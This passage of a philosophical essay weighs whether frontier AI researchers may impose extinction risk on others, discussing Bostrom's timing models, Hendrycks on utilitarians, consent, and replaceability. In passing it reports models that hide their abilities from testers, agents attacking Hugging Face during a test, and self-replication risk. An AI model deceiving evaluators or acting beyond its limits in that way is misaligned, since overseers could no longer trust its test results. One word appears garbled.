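A researcher who accepts Jones's model can therefore justify building AI only if she believes it will deliver the cures. Growth alone would not justify the risk if it is as high as she and her colleagues say it is.

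Jones mentions several things his models leave out. The models treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, though many people think extinction is much worse. The second model also compares using AI now with never using it, leaving out the option of waiting until it is safer. Houlden (2024) extends Jones's work in *The AI Dilemma* by adding the option of pausing for safety research. Houlden later found an error in the code behind the results on pausing. With the corrected code, a pause is best for some parameter values.

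### The case for hurrying

Bostrom thinks building such systems is more like having risky surgery for a fatal illness than playing Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die fairly soon unless medicine improves enormously. His paper considers only the interests of people who already exist.

He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. He supposes that superintelligence could improve medicine enough to keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or when x is below about 97%.

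This figure is less impressive than it looks because, as Bostrom notes, the risk could also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. A launch that was certain to kill 96% of humanity and let the remaining 4% live for 1,400 years would pass the same test, since the average would rise from 40 years to 56. Very few people would call that an improvement. Bostrom also acknowledges that most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. His later models give less weight to additional years in an already long life, so their recommendations are somewhat more cautious.

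The more useful question is how long to wait. In Bostrom's simple timing model, safety research reduces the risk from launching by a fixed proportion every year, while people continue to die of other causes. Waiting is worthwhile as long as it removes more risk from the launch than it adds through ordinary deaths. If m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ the rate afterwards, and r the rate at which safety research reduces the risk, the best time to launch in this model is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

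Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5%, which corresponds to 40 years of remaining life. If safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, under his formula it is best to launch once the risk is below about 19%. Someone who put the risk at 10% would launch immediately, and someone who put it at 50% would wait a little over nine years.

But a death rate of 2.5% a year would mean 200 million deaths a year worldwide, and 170,000 deaths a day is only about 62 million a year. The constant rate gives the right average lifespan but far too many deaths in the early years, which are the years that matter when deciding on a short delay. With the actual rate of about 0.8%, the threshold in the same example falls from 19% to about 6%. Someone who put the risk at 10% should then wait four or five years rather than launch at once.

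In a more elaborate version, Bostrom assumes that safety research will progress fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system. He therefore suggests moving quickly to that point and then pausing, usually for months or a few years, before full deployment. He stresses that this isn't a policy recommendation, partly because a badly run pause could do harm, for instance by driving the work underground or into the military.

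The paper's results also apply to a single researcher. If her work adds 1 in 10 million to extinction risk, that means 800 expected deaths, about as many as ordinary causes kill every seven minutes. Her work therefore saves lives on balance among people now alive if it also brings forward, by more than seven minutes, a technology that would stop nearly all deaths. For the field as a whole, a 10% risk of extinction means 800 million expected deaths, or about thirteen years' worth at the current rate. Hurrying saves lives on balance among the living if it brings the cures forward by more than thirteen years compared with a risk-free route. If that route would take only five years longer, hurrying would be expected to kill far more of them than it saves.

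The gamble is also better for some people than for others. Bostrom expects that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. A healthy researcher in her twenties already has roughly the death rate that Bostrom hopes superintelligence would give everyone. She could wait a decade and lose very little herself, though her parents might not live that long. Bostrom also notes that people who take part in a successful launch might gain "disproportionate profits and glory", but he leaves that outside his analysis. A critic who suspects selfishness would want to look at these private gains, because they give the researcher a reason to hurry that the public doesn't share.

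In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström says he finds the push for speed in Bostrom's paper abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he has more to gain from an early launch than most people.

Another critic, in a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expected people to quote the calculation in support of acceleration while ignoring the moral and practical problems it sets aside. Bostrom, apparently, replied that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct stance, or the one he would endorse all things considered. He regards it as one component of a more complicated view. Examining one component separately is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but a researcher who cites the paper to justify her job needs the whole view, including what it implies about people who don't exist yet.

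### People who don't exist yet

Extinction would prevent all future generations from living, whereas a delay would mostly postpone the benefits they get from AI. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 billion more people will live if humanity survives. A researcher who adds 1 in 10 million to extinction risk causes an expected loss of 10,000 future lives on top of the 800 deaths. Speeding up the cures by seven minutes would offset those deaths but do almost nothing for people born centuries from now.

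Jones gets a similar result when he puts more weight on the future. If γ is 2 and AI brings infinite wealth but no reduction in mortality, the added weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. As the discount rate approaches zero, so does the acceptable risk, because no amount of present wealth is worth endangering an unlimited future.

When AI also halves the death rate, however, counting the future more heavily raises the acceptable risk from 30.4% to 91.2%. Every future generation benefits from longer lives, and in Jones's model lower mortality also means a larger population. A simpler version of his argument assumes that a fixed number of people are born each year. If AI doubled how long each of them lived, someone who cared only about total wellbeing would accept a 50% risk of extinction.

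This follows only if society must take the gamble now or give up longer lives forever. If it could get the same medicine fifty years later at much lower risk, future generations would lose very little by waiting and would be far more likely to exist. So a researcher who counts future people equally has a strong reason to prefer delay, unless she thinks delay wouldn't make the launch safer, or that something else is likely to destroy humanity first.

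The researcher might deny that failing to create people harms anyone. A reply to critics in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* points out that voters and governments give little weight to people not yet conceived, and not much to foreigners who already exist. Governments do behave this way, but that is hardly evidence that they are right to. And a researcher who sets aside future people still has to justify the risk she imposes on the 8 billion people alive now.

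### People who would count future AIs

Some people would also count the wellbeing of AI systems, which could reverse the argument again. *Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, 2026) argues that counting it makes some researchers dangerous. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety and has a tie to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. He told TIME that he holds no equity in xAI and takes a salary of $1 a year to avoid conflicts of interest.

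Hendrycks's targets are utilitarians, who hold that we should maximise total wellbeing, no matter whose it is. If AI systems can be happy, a universe full of them might contain vastly more happiness than humans could ever have. Hendrycks accepts that perhaps no utilitarian at an AI company would endorse human extinction for the sake of this. He worries about cases where they must choose between guaranteeing human survival and keeping a good chance of all that happiness. Suppose the public voted to keep humans in control and to limit what AIs may do. A utilitarian who thought this policy would waste most of the possible happiness might release AIs that could take over, and accept some risk that they would wipe out humanity.

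Hendrycks separates these people from accelerationists, who think more intelligent beings should replace us because evolution tends that way. He quotes the researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates that about 5% of AI professionals accept extinction on evolutionary grounds and about 10% accept it because they think AI will be morally superior. These figures are guesses, not survey results. To show that utilitarians have influence, Hendrycks points largely to social and family ties between senior staff at Anthropic and founders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Such ties, including who shared a house in 2016, are poor evidence of what anyone would risk in 2026.

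Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, raised some good objections. One observed that effective altruists are almost obsessively worried about human extinction. Utilitarians can also doubt that AIs will have any wellbeing, or fear that it will be negative. Another commenter pointed out that someone who wants a universe of happy AIs still has to solve alignment, since a misaligned AI would pursue arbitrary goals rather than anybody's happiness. That would give even Hendrycks's utilitarians a reason for caution. But a reply noted that an AI that did care about its own wellbeing might succeed in securing it while killing everyone.

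If Hendrycks is right about these researchers, they are close to the opposite of selfish. They would risk their own lives, and their children's, to benefit beings they will never meet. Their fault would be doing far too little to protect people alive today, which is also what critics accuse the well-paid researcher of.

Hendrycks's alternative is a theory called Eigenism, which weights people's concern for others by how closely connected they are. Hendrycks means it to keep humans ahead of AIs, and it matches the common belief that parents may care more about their own children than about strangers. A forum commenter objected that it could also justify favouring one's own sex or race, though he acknowledged that Hendrycks denies this for race.

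A researcher whose mother is dying is much more closely connected to her than to 8 billion strangers. If she may give that connection enough weight, she could use Eigenism to justify rushing towards a cure at everyone else's risk. Hendrycks needs to limit how far people may favour those close to them, just as Scheffler needed to limit M.

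## Exposing other people to a risk they have not accepted

Dana, who joined her AI lab to prevent disaster, isn't selfish, but she may still be wronging people. She makes models more capable, though she accepts Hubinger's estimate of the danger. A critic can ignore her motives altogether and argue like this:

1. Frontier work exposes other people to a serious risk of death.
2. Those people have not agreed to it.
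3. They do not share in any fair practice that would make the risk acceptable without their agreement.
4. So the work wrongs them.

The argument depends on the premise that we may not put other people in serious danger unless they agree or a fair practice covers it. It applies to risk imposition, which means acting in ways that raise the probability of harm to others, whether or not the harm occurs. The argument doesn't apply to Mona, because her safety tests lower that probability.

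*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) begins with a taxi approaching a canal bridge that has started to lift. The driver asks his passengers, you and your two closest relatives, whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, so you would say no. Häggström compares this with Sam Altman's decision in August 2025 about whether OpenAI should release GPT-5. Altman had no reliable estimate of the probability of disaster, the risk extended to all of humanity, and unlike the taxi driver, he had asked few or none of the people exposed to it.

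Häggström admits that GPT-5 might do far more good than saving five minutes, but he still thinks Altman has a stronger duty of restraint than the driver. Whether he is right depends on how much good is at stake. If one passenger were having a heart attack and the hospital was across the canal, a 1% risk might be well worth taking, though the driver should still ask the other passengers first. People who hope AI will cure fatal diseases think they are in roughly that position.

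### How much risk is too much

Everybody imposes some risk on everybody else. Häggström points out that crossing a street could set off a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe. He puts the probability above 10⁻³⁰, or one in a million trillion trillion, and he would not worry about an AI model with a risk that small.

A one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people is harder to dismiss, because it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Häggström gives that figure serious weight but doesn't base his case on it. Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss is the method of Pascal's Wager, the seventeenth-century argument that even a small chance of eternal reward is worth a life of belief, and it soon leads to absurd conclusions. Bostrom once estimated that 10¹⁶ people might live on Earth in the future. If we count them, the same one-in-a-million risk amounts to 10 billion expected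 lives lost. On some of his larger estimates, which include settling other galaxies, even a 10⁻³⁰ risk amounts to trillions, so the method would rule out even crossing the street.

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Sven Ove Hansson (2004) gives another reason to be careful with expected deaths. They are a good guide when accidents are frequent and independent. If a seat-belt law cuts expected road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, it will save about 100 people a year, because good and bad luck average out. Extinction can happen only once, so there is nothing to average. This weakens both the critic's calculations and any defence of the work that relies on AI saving more lives, on average, than it ends.

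Insiders' estimates are far too high for puzzles about tiny probabilities to matter. Hubinger's estimate, converted to a yearly risk, is about 15 times a healthy 20-year-old's chance of dying from any cause in a year. It also exceeds the world's yearly death rate, so if he is right, AI is a bigger threat to the average person than all other causes of death combined.

Dana's own contribution is much smaller. At the earlier illustrative figure of 1 in 10 million, most people would ignore the danger she adds to their lives. So if the insiders are anywhere near right, the premise about serious risk holds for frontier work as a whole, but it is much weaker for a single researcher.

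### The Faust parameter

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote *Should GPT exist?* in February 2023, while he was working on AI safety at OpenAI. In it, he defined someone's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

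Häggström uses "Faust parameter" more broadly, for the highest extinction risk at which someone would let AI development continue. Some readers also mistook the 2% for Aaronson's estimate of the actual danger. Aaronson replied in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that he had never said so, but when he estimated the probability that the race to build generative AI would play a central role in human extinction, he also got about 2%. He thought the race at least as likely to play a central role in saving humanity, and he favoured proceeding "with extreme caution". Häggström says only that his own Faust parameter is far below the current risk, which he puts well into double-digit percentages.

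A Faust parameter describes the highest risk a person would accept, which is different from the risk that person may impose on others. Suppose five people have parameters of 0, 0.1%, 1%, 2% and 10%. If all five must agree, they can't take any risk. If a majority is enough, they can take a risk of up to 1%, and at that level two of them face more risk than they would accept. If the person with the 10% parameter works at a frontier lab and follows her own judgement, she may expose the other four to more risk than any of them would accept.

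People who agree on a 2% limit can still easily exceed it. Häggström warns against applying the limit to each release separately, because GPT-6, GPT-7 and every new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek would then each be allowed a 2% risk. If each release independently has a probability p of causing extinction, the chance that at least one of n releases causes it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Number of releases | Total risk at 2% each | Total risk at 0.1% each |
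|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 1.0% |
| 35 | 50.7% | 3.4% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 9.5% |

If each release carries a 2% risk of extinction, extinction becomes more likely than not by the 35th release. To keep the total risk from 35 releases within 2%, each could carry a risk of only about 0.058%, or one in 1,700.

Assuming that the risks are independent may overstate the danger. If the危险 comes from one shared unknown, such as whether standard training gives very capable models hidden goals, 35 similar releases might carry little more risk than one. But later models are usually more capable than earlier ones, so the risk of each release may be rising. Either way, a lab can't sensibly judge each release as if it were the only one.

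### The Trinity test

In July 1945 the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, prepared for its first test explosion, called Trinity. Häggström recounts that some uncertainty remained about whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Most of the physicists thought it wouldn't, and three of them concluded in a report that ignition was very unlikely. But they ended the report by writing that the complexity of the argument and the lack of good experimental evidence "makes further work on the subject highly desirable".

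The test went ahead, and the atmosphere did not burn. Physicists now know that it couldn't have, but Häggström argues that the people in charge didn't know this at the time. He sees the same pattern in OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI's technical report concluded that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, but added that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks".

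The comparison with Trinity is imperfect. The physicists' report is dated 1946, a year after the test, so its last sentence isn't evidence of what anyone had read by July 1945. The physicists also had a theory they largely understood, and their calculations from it were reassuring. AI researchers have no comparable theory, and many of them think the danger is alarmingly high. If Trinity was acceptable because of those reassuring calculations, a frontier lab can't use it as a precedent.

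A good outcome does not show that a gamble was acceptable. In one of Hansson's examples, an engineer lets a very heavy load cross a bridge without reinforcing it first, although there is a 50% chance that the bridge will collapse. The bridge holds. If we judged her only by the result, we would have to say she acted rightly, which few people would accept.

Häggström thinks AI developers should have to show that the risk is small before releasing a model. Another of Hansson's examples helps to explain why. Someone who has carefully checked a revolver and found it empty can say he knows it is unloaded. If another person then points it at his head and asks whether she may pull the trigger, he can still reasonably say no, because a mistake could now kill him.

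According to Häggström, labs can't demonstrate this with their present tests. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, and a clever enough model may hide its abilities from the testers. Labs can trust the results only if they already know that the model isn't deceiving them, which is one of the things they need to find out. They also have to run a dangerous model to test it. Eleven months after he wrote this, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

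Failing to prove that a system is safe doesn't prove that it is dangerous. A researcher who thinks the risk is negligible may therefore find Häggström's demand excessive, but one who thinks the risk is 10% can't make that objection.

### Why people may drive

If it were always wrong to expose people to danger without their agreement, driving would be wrong. The American philosopher Robert Nozick, who defended strong individual rights, discussed this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Hansson explains that Nozick asked how likely a violation of someone's rights must be before imposing that risk is itself a violation. According to a research project description from Stockholm University, Nozick was the first to examine what risk means for theories of moral rights.

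Nozick was unconvinced by the obvious solution, which is a cut-off probability, say one in a million, below which the right no longer applies. People who believe in such rights say that stealing even a pin violates them. Since they set no minimum size for certain harms, he argued, they have no principled way to set a minimum probability for uncertain ones. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, adds that a cut-off is implausible if it ignores the benefits of taking the risk. We accept more danger from a speeding ambulance, for example, than from a joyrider.

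Nozick did allow communities to forbid some risky conduct. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) describes his argument that people who enforce their own rights, instead of leaving it to a dominant protection agency, expose their neighbours to violence and the fear of it. He concluded that the agency may stop them but must compensate them. By the same reasoning, the public could stop Dana's work but might owe her something for her lost career. On the earlier illustrative figures, paying all of OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees their average stock award to stay at home would cost about $6 billion a year, which is less than the $8 billion expected loss from a single researcher's work.

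Hansson begins with a right not to face danger from other people's actions, then asks what could override it. He considers a series of rules, each designed to fix a problem with the one before.

| Someone may be exposed to a risk if... | Problem |
|---|---|
| it brings a greater benefit to anyone | A factory could endanger its neighbours for the good of everyone else in Sweden |
| it brings a greater benefit to her | It would stop nearly all traffic, since a stranger's driving is no use to her |
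| it benefits her, or others run the same risk in a practice that benefits her | It allows driving, but not exchanges of different risks and benefits, such as living near one factory and using the products of another |
| it is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage | It allows these exchanges, but the system could still be very unequal |

Elsewhere Hansson adds that the system must be equitable.

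Driving poses a similar problem for contractualists, who hold that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle permitting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism gives the example of Bob, who benefits from cars all his life until a careful driver kills him while he is walking his dog. If we judge driving after the fact, or *ex post*, Bob has a powerful objection to it. Somebody in any large city is virtually certain to be killed this way, so judging *ex post* seems to forbid driving altogether. If we judge it in advance, or *ex ante*, Bob faces a very small risk and almost certain benefits, so he has no reasonable objection.

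Most contractualists now judge a risk at least partly in advance, before anyone knows whom it will harm. The encyclopedia counts the philosopher Johann Frick among them. Contractualists want the number of people affected to matter, but they don't want many small conveniences together to outweigh one person's death. The subtitle of Frick's *Contractualism and social risk: How to count the numbers without aggregating* (2015) describes this aim. *The Luckless and the Doomed* defends judging afterwards, once the outcome is known, as a view still worth considering.

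The choice between these approaches matters much less for extinction. In traffic, each person's risk is tiny, but somebody's death is almost certain. If AI will kill either everyone or no one, each person's chance of dying equals the chance that anyone dies. If that chance is 10%, everyone can object in advance to a 10% risk of their own death. If we judge by the outcome instead, there is a 10% chance that 8 billion people will have the strongest possible objection and nobody will be left to enjoy the benefits.

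*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes that the strength of people's objections should depend on the objective risk, not on how likely the harm seems from the evidence. On a simple reading, nobody had grounds to object that the Trinity test might ignite the atmosphere, because it never could have. But the physicists couldn't have used that fact to decide whether to go ahead, because they didn't know the objective risk. AI researchers today don't know the objective risk of their work either.

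### Whether frontier AI is a fair practice

Driving is fair partly because most people it endangers also benefit from it, and because drivers expose one another to similar danger. A few thousand people at frontier AI labs are exposing 8 billion others to risk, almost none of whom could endanger them in a comparable way.

A defender of the labs could reply that Hansson's rule allows unequal risks as long as the system works to each person's advantage, and that AI might bring cures and wealth to everybody. But the rule applies to each individual, so a gamble that is worthwhile on average can still violate it. A gamble that suits the old and the sick may be terrible for a healthy child. It is also hard to call the system equitable when everyone risks their life but the owners of lab shares stand to gain most of the money.

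Another of the encyclopedia's examples is Jeb, an Amish farmer who rejects modern life and doesn't want its benefits. He lives under a flight path that nobody consulted him about, and debris from a plane kills him. The best contractualist reply is that Jeb, like everyone else, benefits from living in a society where people may pursue their own way of life, even though this sometimes exposes others to small risks.

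That reply doesn't apply to a 10% risk of extinction, which threatens Jeb's way of life along with everyone else's. If society let ten groups each take such a risk, and the risks were independent, humanity would have a 35% chance of surviving all ten.

If Dana says that her own contribution is tiny, Jeb can still object to the total risk. Contractualists ask whether people could reject a general principle, and a principle that permits her work permits the same work by everyone in her position.

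Fair practices that impose risks often compensate the people who are harmed. Cai (2022) notes in *Just Social Risk Imposition and the Demand for Fair Risk Sharing* that many of the risks citizens face are by-products of how their society has arranged its institutions. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that contractualists who judge risks only in advance can't explain why victims should receive compensation. A driver's insurance could pay Bob's family, but after human extinction nobody would be left to pay or be paid, so labs could compensate people only beforehand, for bearing the risk. At the $10 million per life used earlier, a 10% risk would cost $1 million per person, or $8 quadrillion in total, which no company or government could afford.

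T. M. Scanlon, who developed this form of contractualism, describes a case in which city officials are morally permitted to expose people to danger. They need to remove hazardous waste, and the work will release chemicals that can damage the lungs of anyone nearby, but leaving the waste in place would be more dangerous. The officials warn everyone and put up barriers, and people who stay indoors will be safe.

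AI researchers have warned of extinction, but people can't protect themselves from it by avoiding AI. Someone who has never used a chatbot faces the same risk as someone who uses one every day. According to Aaronson, 100 million people had signed up to ChatGPT by early 2023. They were choosing a product, and could not have opted out of the risk by refusing it.

### What asking everyone would involve

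Even if building superintelligence is like risky surgery, as Bostrom thinks, surgeons may not operate on a competent patient who refuses, even when the operation is clearly in the patient's interest. Good odds are a reason to recommend the operation, but the patient decides. The trouble with AI is that people can't each decide for themselves, because either all 8 billion have the operation or none do.

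Hansson thinks that giving everyone a veto over the risks they are exposed to would create a "society of stalemates", in which I could stop you driving through my town and you could stop me heating my house with coal. Häggström agrees that such vetoes would halt technological progress. He also cites Hansson's view that anything weaker than a veto doesn't deserve to be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

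People have not agreed to the risk from frontier AI, but by this standard the same is true of nearly every large project. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, gives liquefied natural gas plants as an example of a danger that people tend to face involuntarily. If the public permits such plants, it does so collectively, so a critic of frontier AI work also needs to show that AI lacks collective permission.

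Häggström would require democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it well. He says we have had neither. Such an election would mean little unless voters could say no and the labs would then stop. Voters would also need a chance to reconsider as models improved, because someone who accepts a 2% risk once has not accepted it 35 times. People outside the countries that host the labs would need a vote too, since a catastrophe would also kill them.

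Even a fair vote could wrong the people who lose it. Hansson imagines a gas leak at a chemical factory. The factory can send in a repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or let the gas out and expose 10,000 neighbours to a 0.1% risk of death each. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths instead of 10, and if everyone voted for their own safety he would lose by 10,000 to 1. Hansson thinks a rational decision-maker could still refuse to send him.

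A vote on AI would be fairer than that in one respect, because the majority would be risking their own lives too. But they might have fewer years to lose than the people they outvoted. A thirty-year-old could reasonably resent being outvoted by pensioners who wanted the cures AI might bring.

Opinion polls are a poor substitute for such a vote, but they give some idea of what people want. Häggström says they suggest a silent majority, at least in the West, for slowing the race towards superintelligence. He cites a 2023 article on American opposition to AI smarter than humans, and a 2025 one reporting that the British public wanted stricter AI rules than its government did. Both predate the incidents of 2026 and leave out most of the world. People can also want stricter rules and still accept some risk. Still, anyone who claims that the public has tacitly agreed to the gamble would need contrary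 evidence.

### Permission from governments, law and history

Aaronson answers the question of who gave AI companies the right to release their models by asking who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, electric power, cars, radio and the Internet. Societies have usually let inventors go ahead and dealt with the upheaval later, and most people today are glad they did.

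This is a good reply to people who object that AI will change society without permission, but a weaker one to people worried about extinction, because printers did not think their presses had a 10% chance of killing everybody. Aaronson accepts that for people who think AI is likely to wipe out humanity, nothing else is relevant. He was defending language models when, as far as he knew, ChatGPT had killed no one, and his estimate of the danger was far below Hubinger's.

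Aaronson makes a better argument about the dangers of refusing a technology. In the 1970s and 1980s, activists fought nuclear power to protect people. He thinks they made the world more dependent on fossil fuels and so helped cause today's climate crisis. Nobody asked the victims of climate change whether they accepted that risk. Similarly, people who stop AI could condemn patients to die of diseases it would have cured.

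A critic could answer that failing to cure someone is less serious than endangering them. But a government that bans a technology does more than fail to help, so a ban would need public authority too. A mistaken ban is still easier to correct because a later government could lift it, although that would be too late for patients who had already died.

The most serious reply to the charge that AI researchers impose a risk others haven't accepted is that elected governments already decide which dangers their citizens must live with. They approve roads and airports without getting permission from everyone who might be harmed. Legislators have known for years that the heads of leading AI labs signed a 2023 statement on extinction risk. By still allowing frontier AI development, they have arguably accepted the risk on their citizens' behalf.

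In an Indian Express column on Coxon's resignation, Sharma and Monalisa argue that the companies still largely make the important decisions. Voters can remove a government, but they can't see what happens inside a frontier lab and have little or no influence over it. The column says the public should not have to rely on employees speaking out to learn that something may be going wrong. If legislators lack the information needed to judge the risk, their inaction is weak evidence that they have accepted it.

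Existing law doesn't settle the matter either. An activity can be legal because lawmakers considered it and approved, or because they never considered it. Governments that permit driving require drivers to pass a test, obey speed limits and carry insurance, and these rules are a large part of what makes driving fair to pedestrians. A researcher who defends her work as legal would need to show that the law gives similar protection to the people she endangers.

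No single legislature could give Dana all the permission she needs. The leading labs are in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population. If Congress openly debated the insiders' estimates and voted to go ahead under strict conditions, she could fairly say that her country had accepted the risk, but not that the rest of the world had.

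## The argument that one researcher makes no difference

Geoffrey Hinton told Bostrom in 2015 that the prospect of discovery was too sweet. In 2023 he quit Google and spoke of regretting his life's work. Fortune (2023) reports that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". He repeated the excuse to Ben Lazarus of The Spectator but said he had no real regrets, partly because the benefits of AI had looked great until very recently.

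A researcher who starts frontier work today and accepts Hubinger's estimate can't claim that the danger was hard to see, but she can still say that somebody else would do the work. People often add that one person's part in such a large effort is too small to matter, but either claim can be true without the other. A chief executive with an equally able deputy is replaceable, even though the job matters enormously. A volunteer who tidies up some of a lab's code may have no replacement and still have hardly any effect.

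The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined both claims in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). His main example is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that his country would do better without such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover observes that the same defence would cover contract killers and the man in charge of a gas chamber, because somebody will always take those jobs. Most people would reject the defence in those cases, but Glover thinks it is very hard for consequentialists like himself, who judge acts only by their consequences, to refute it.

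### How much a replacement would do anyway

Suppose 10,000 people do frontier work and together create a 10% risk of extinction. Their average share is a 1 in 100,000 risk, or 80,000 expected deaths. But if one researcher left and a similar person took over, most of that harm would happen anyway. Her counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if she does the work and what happens if she doesn't, could be much smaller than her share. If her replacement would cause 99% of the same harm, she adds a risk of 1 in 10 million, the figure used earlier for a single researcher, or 800 expected deaths.

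The headcount and the 99% are both illustrative. But 800 deaths is still a lot, so she can say she makes no difference only if replacement is nearly perfect. Replacement would have to remove about 99.999% of her effect to bring the figure below one death.

Hiring delays alone make it unlikely that a lab would lose as little as 1% of a researcher's work if she left. Suppose she would have stayed for four years, and the lab loses the equivalent of six months of her work while it finds and trains a replacement. That is an eighth of the work she would have done. If the replacement is also 5% less productive, the total loss rises to about 17%. To keep the loss to 1%, the lab could lose only about 15 days of work over the four years, even if the replacement were just as good as she was.

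| Share of her effect that replacement removes | Extinction risk she adds | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 200,000 | 40,000 |
| 83% | About 1 in 590,000 | 13,500 |
| 99% | 1 in 10 million | 800 |
| 99.999% | 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 |

If the newcomer leaves another frontier lab, that lab has a vacancy to fill, which may create a vacancy at a third. This continues until somebody joins from outside the field or a lab leaves a post empty. The total number of people doing frontier work is what matters in the end.

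A textbook model of the labour market gives a rough estimate of how far others would replace a qualified researcher who leaves the field for good. Her departure raises pay slightly, which attracts some outsiders and leads labs to create slightly fewer posts. Total employment falls by d/(s + d) of a person, where s and d measure how strongly the supply of researchers and the number of posts respond to pay. If the two are equal, employment falls by half a person. For replacements to offset 99% of her departure, supply would have to respond to pay 99 times as strongly as the number of posts does.

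Labs could easily replace a researcher who left if they had a fixed number of posts and a long queue of excellent applicants. OpenAI's average stock award of $1.5 million suggests otherwise, since companies rarely pay so much for people they can easily replace. It isn't proof, because shares can rise in value after a company grants them, and labs also pay people to stop them taking what they know to a competitor. The argument for replaceability is stronger when a lab has more good ideas than computing power to test them, because losing one researcher may then barely slow its work.

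If a replacement would do 99% of the harm, he would presumably also do 99% of the good. A researcher who discounts her part in a possible catastrophe for this reason must therefore discount her credit for helping to cure Alzheimer's by the same proportion. She still receives her full pay, however. The 8,000-fold weight on her own interests calculated earlier already allows for 99% replacement.

### What refusing can change

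Glover himself replies that the weapons scientist has counted too few consequences. If the scientist turns the job down, he can look for research that does some good. The rival who takes the job instead probably wasn't choosing his work for its social value, so the world may lose little when he gives up whatever else he would have done.

The scientist's choice also affects his colleagues. If he accepts the job, people who respect him may think better of weapons research, while the rivals he beat will probably only complain about the job market. If he refuses on principle, he makes the work slightly less respectable and can campaign against it without seeming hypocritical. Glover writes that "acts of moral independence help to create a climate where social pressures are less".

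Such a signal can matter more than the lost work, though a researcher who leaves quietly sends hardly any. Suppose a public resignation had a 1 in 100,000 chance of prompting a policy change that halved a 10% extinction risk. That would prevent 4,000 expected deaths, five times the 800 that remain after 99% replacement. The probability is invented, and a resignation could also do harm by removing a cautious voice from the lab.

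Departures can also build on one another, in what Glover calls a spiral. For example, when people sell a currency, confidence in it drops and more people sell. If enough researchers left, the work might lose prestige and become harder to staff, and the first few to leave would have had far more effect than the loss of their own work. Nobody can predict whether or where such a spiral would begin.

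Researchers could try to solve this by promising to leave only if enough others do the same, since a lab can replace one pretraining researcher much more easily than a thousand at once. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) discusses such conditional promises for situations where each person does better by carrying on but everyone does worse if they all do. He thinks unanimous agreement is hard to get in a large group, but a promise that takes effect once, say, 30% of staff have made it wouldn't need unanimity.

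Glover admits that these wider effects don't always defeat the excuse. An obscure scientist with a large family, little money and no other job prospects might do more good by taking the weapons job. Most frontier researchers have better options, since people with their skills can usually earn a good living elsewhere.

### George the chemist

Bernard Williams, another British philosopher, thought that even a scientist in that position could be right to refuse. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), which he wrote with J. J. C. Smart, he describes George, a newly qualified chemist in poor health with small children. His wife's job supports the family, and the strain is hurting the children. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If George declines, the job will go to a man with no scruples who would pursue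 the research more eagerly, which is partly why the colleague wants George to take it.

A utilitarian would say that George should obviously accept, because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams thinks this is wrong, because it leaves out the idea that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does". If the rival develops a weapon, that is something the rival did, even if George could have prevented it.

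Williams also argues that the utilitarian answer undermines George's integrity. George's opposition to these weapons is a commitment that shapes what his life is about. The utilitarian wants him to set it aside because another man is keen on weapons, and if that man lost interest, George would have to change his mind again. This would make George little more than a channel through which other people's plans produce the best available result.

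This is a good defence of someone who has built her life around opposing superintelligence and turns down a job at a frontier lab. It is less useful for criticising people who accept. Piet, who does pretraining research because he loves the problem, could say that solving it is what his life is about and that leaving would violate his integrity. Williams explains why George may refuse a job, but Piet's commitment to his work doesn't permit him to endanger other people.

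### Average shares and actual effects

An average of 1 in 100,000 may not be the amount that any one person adds. One of the "mistakes in moral mathematics" that Parfit describes is crediting each member of a group with an equal share of what the group achieves. In one of his examples, floodwater is rising around a hundred trapped miners. Four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that will save them, and you could be the fifth. Equal shares would credit you with saving twenty lives, but the other four can save all the miners without you. If you could save ten people elsewhere, you should do that instead.

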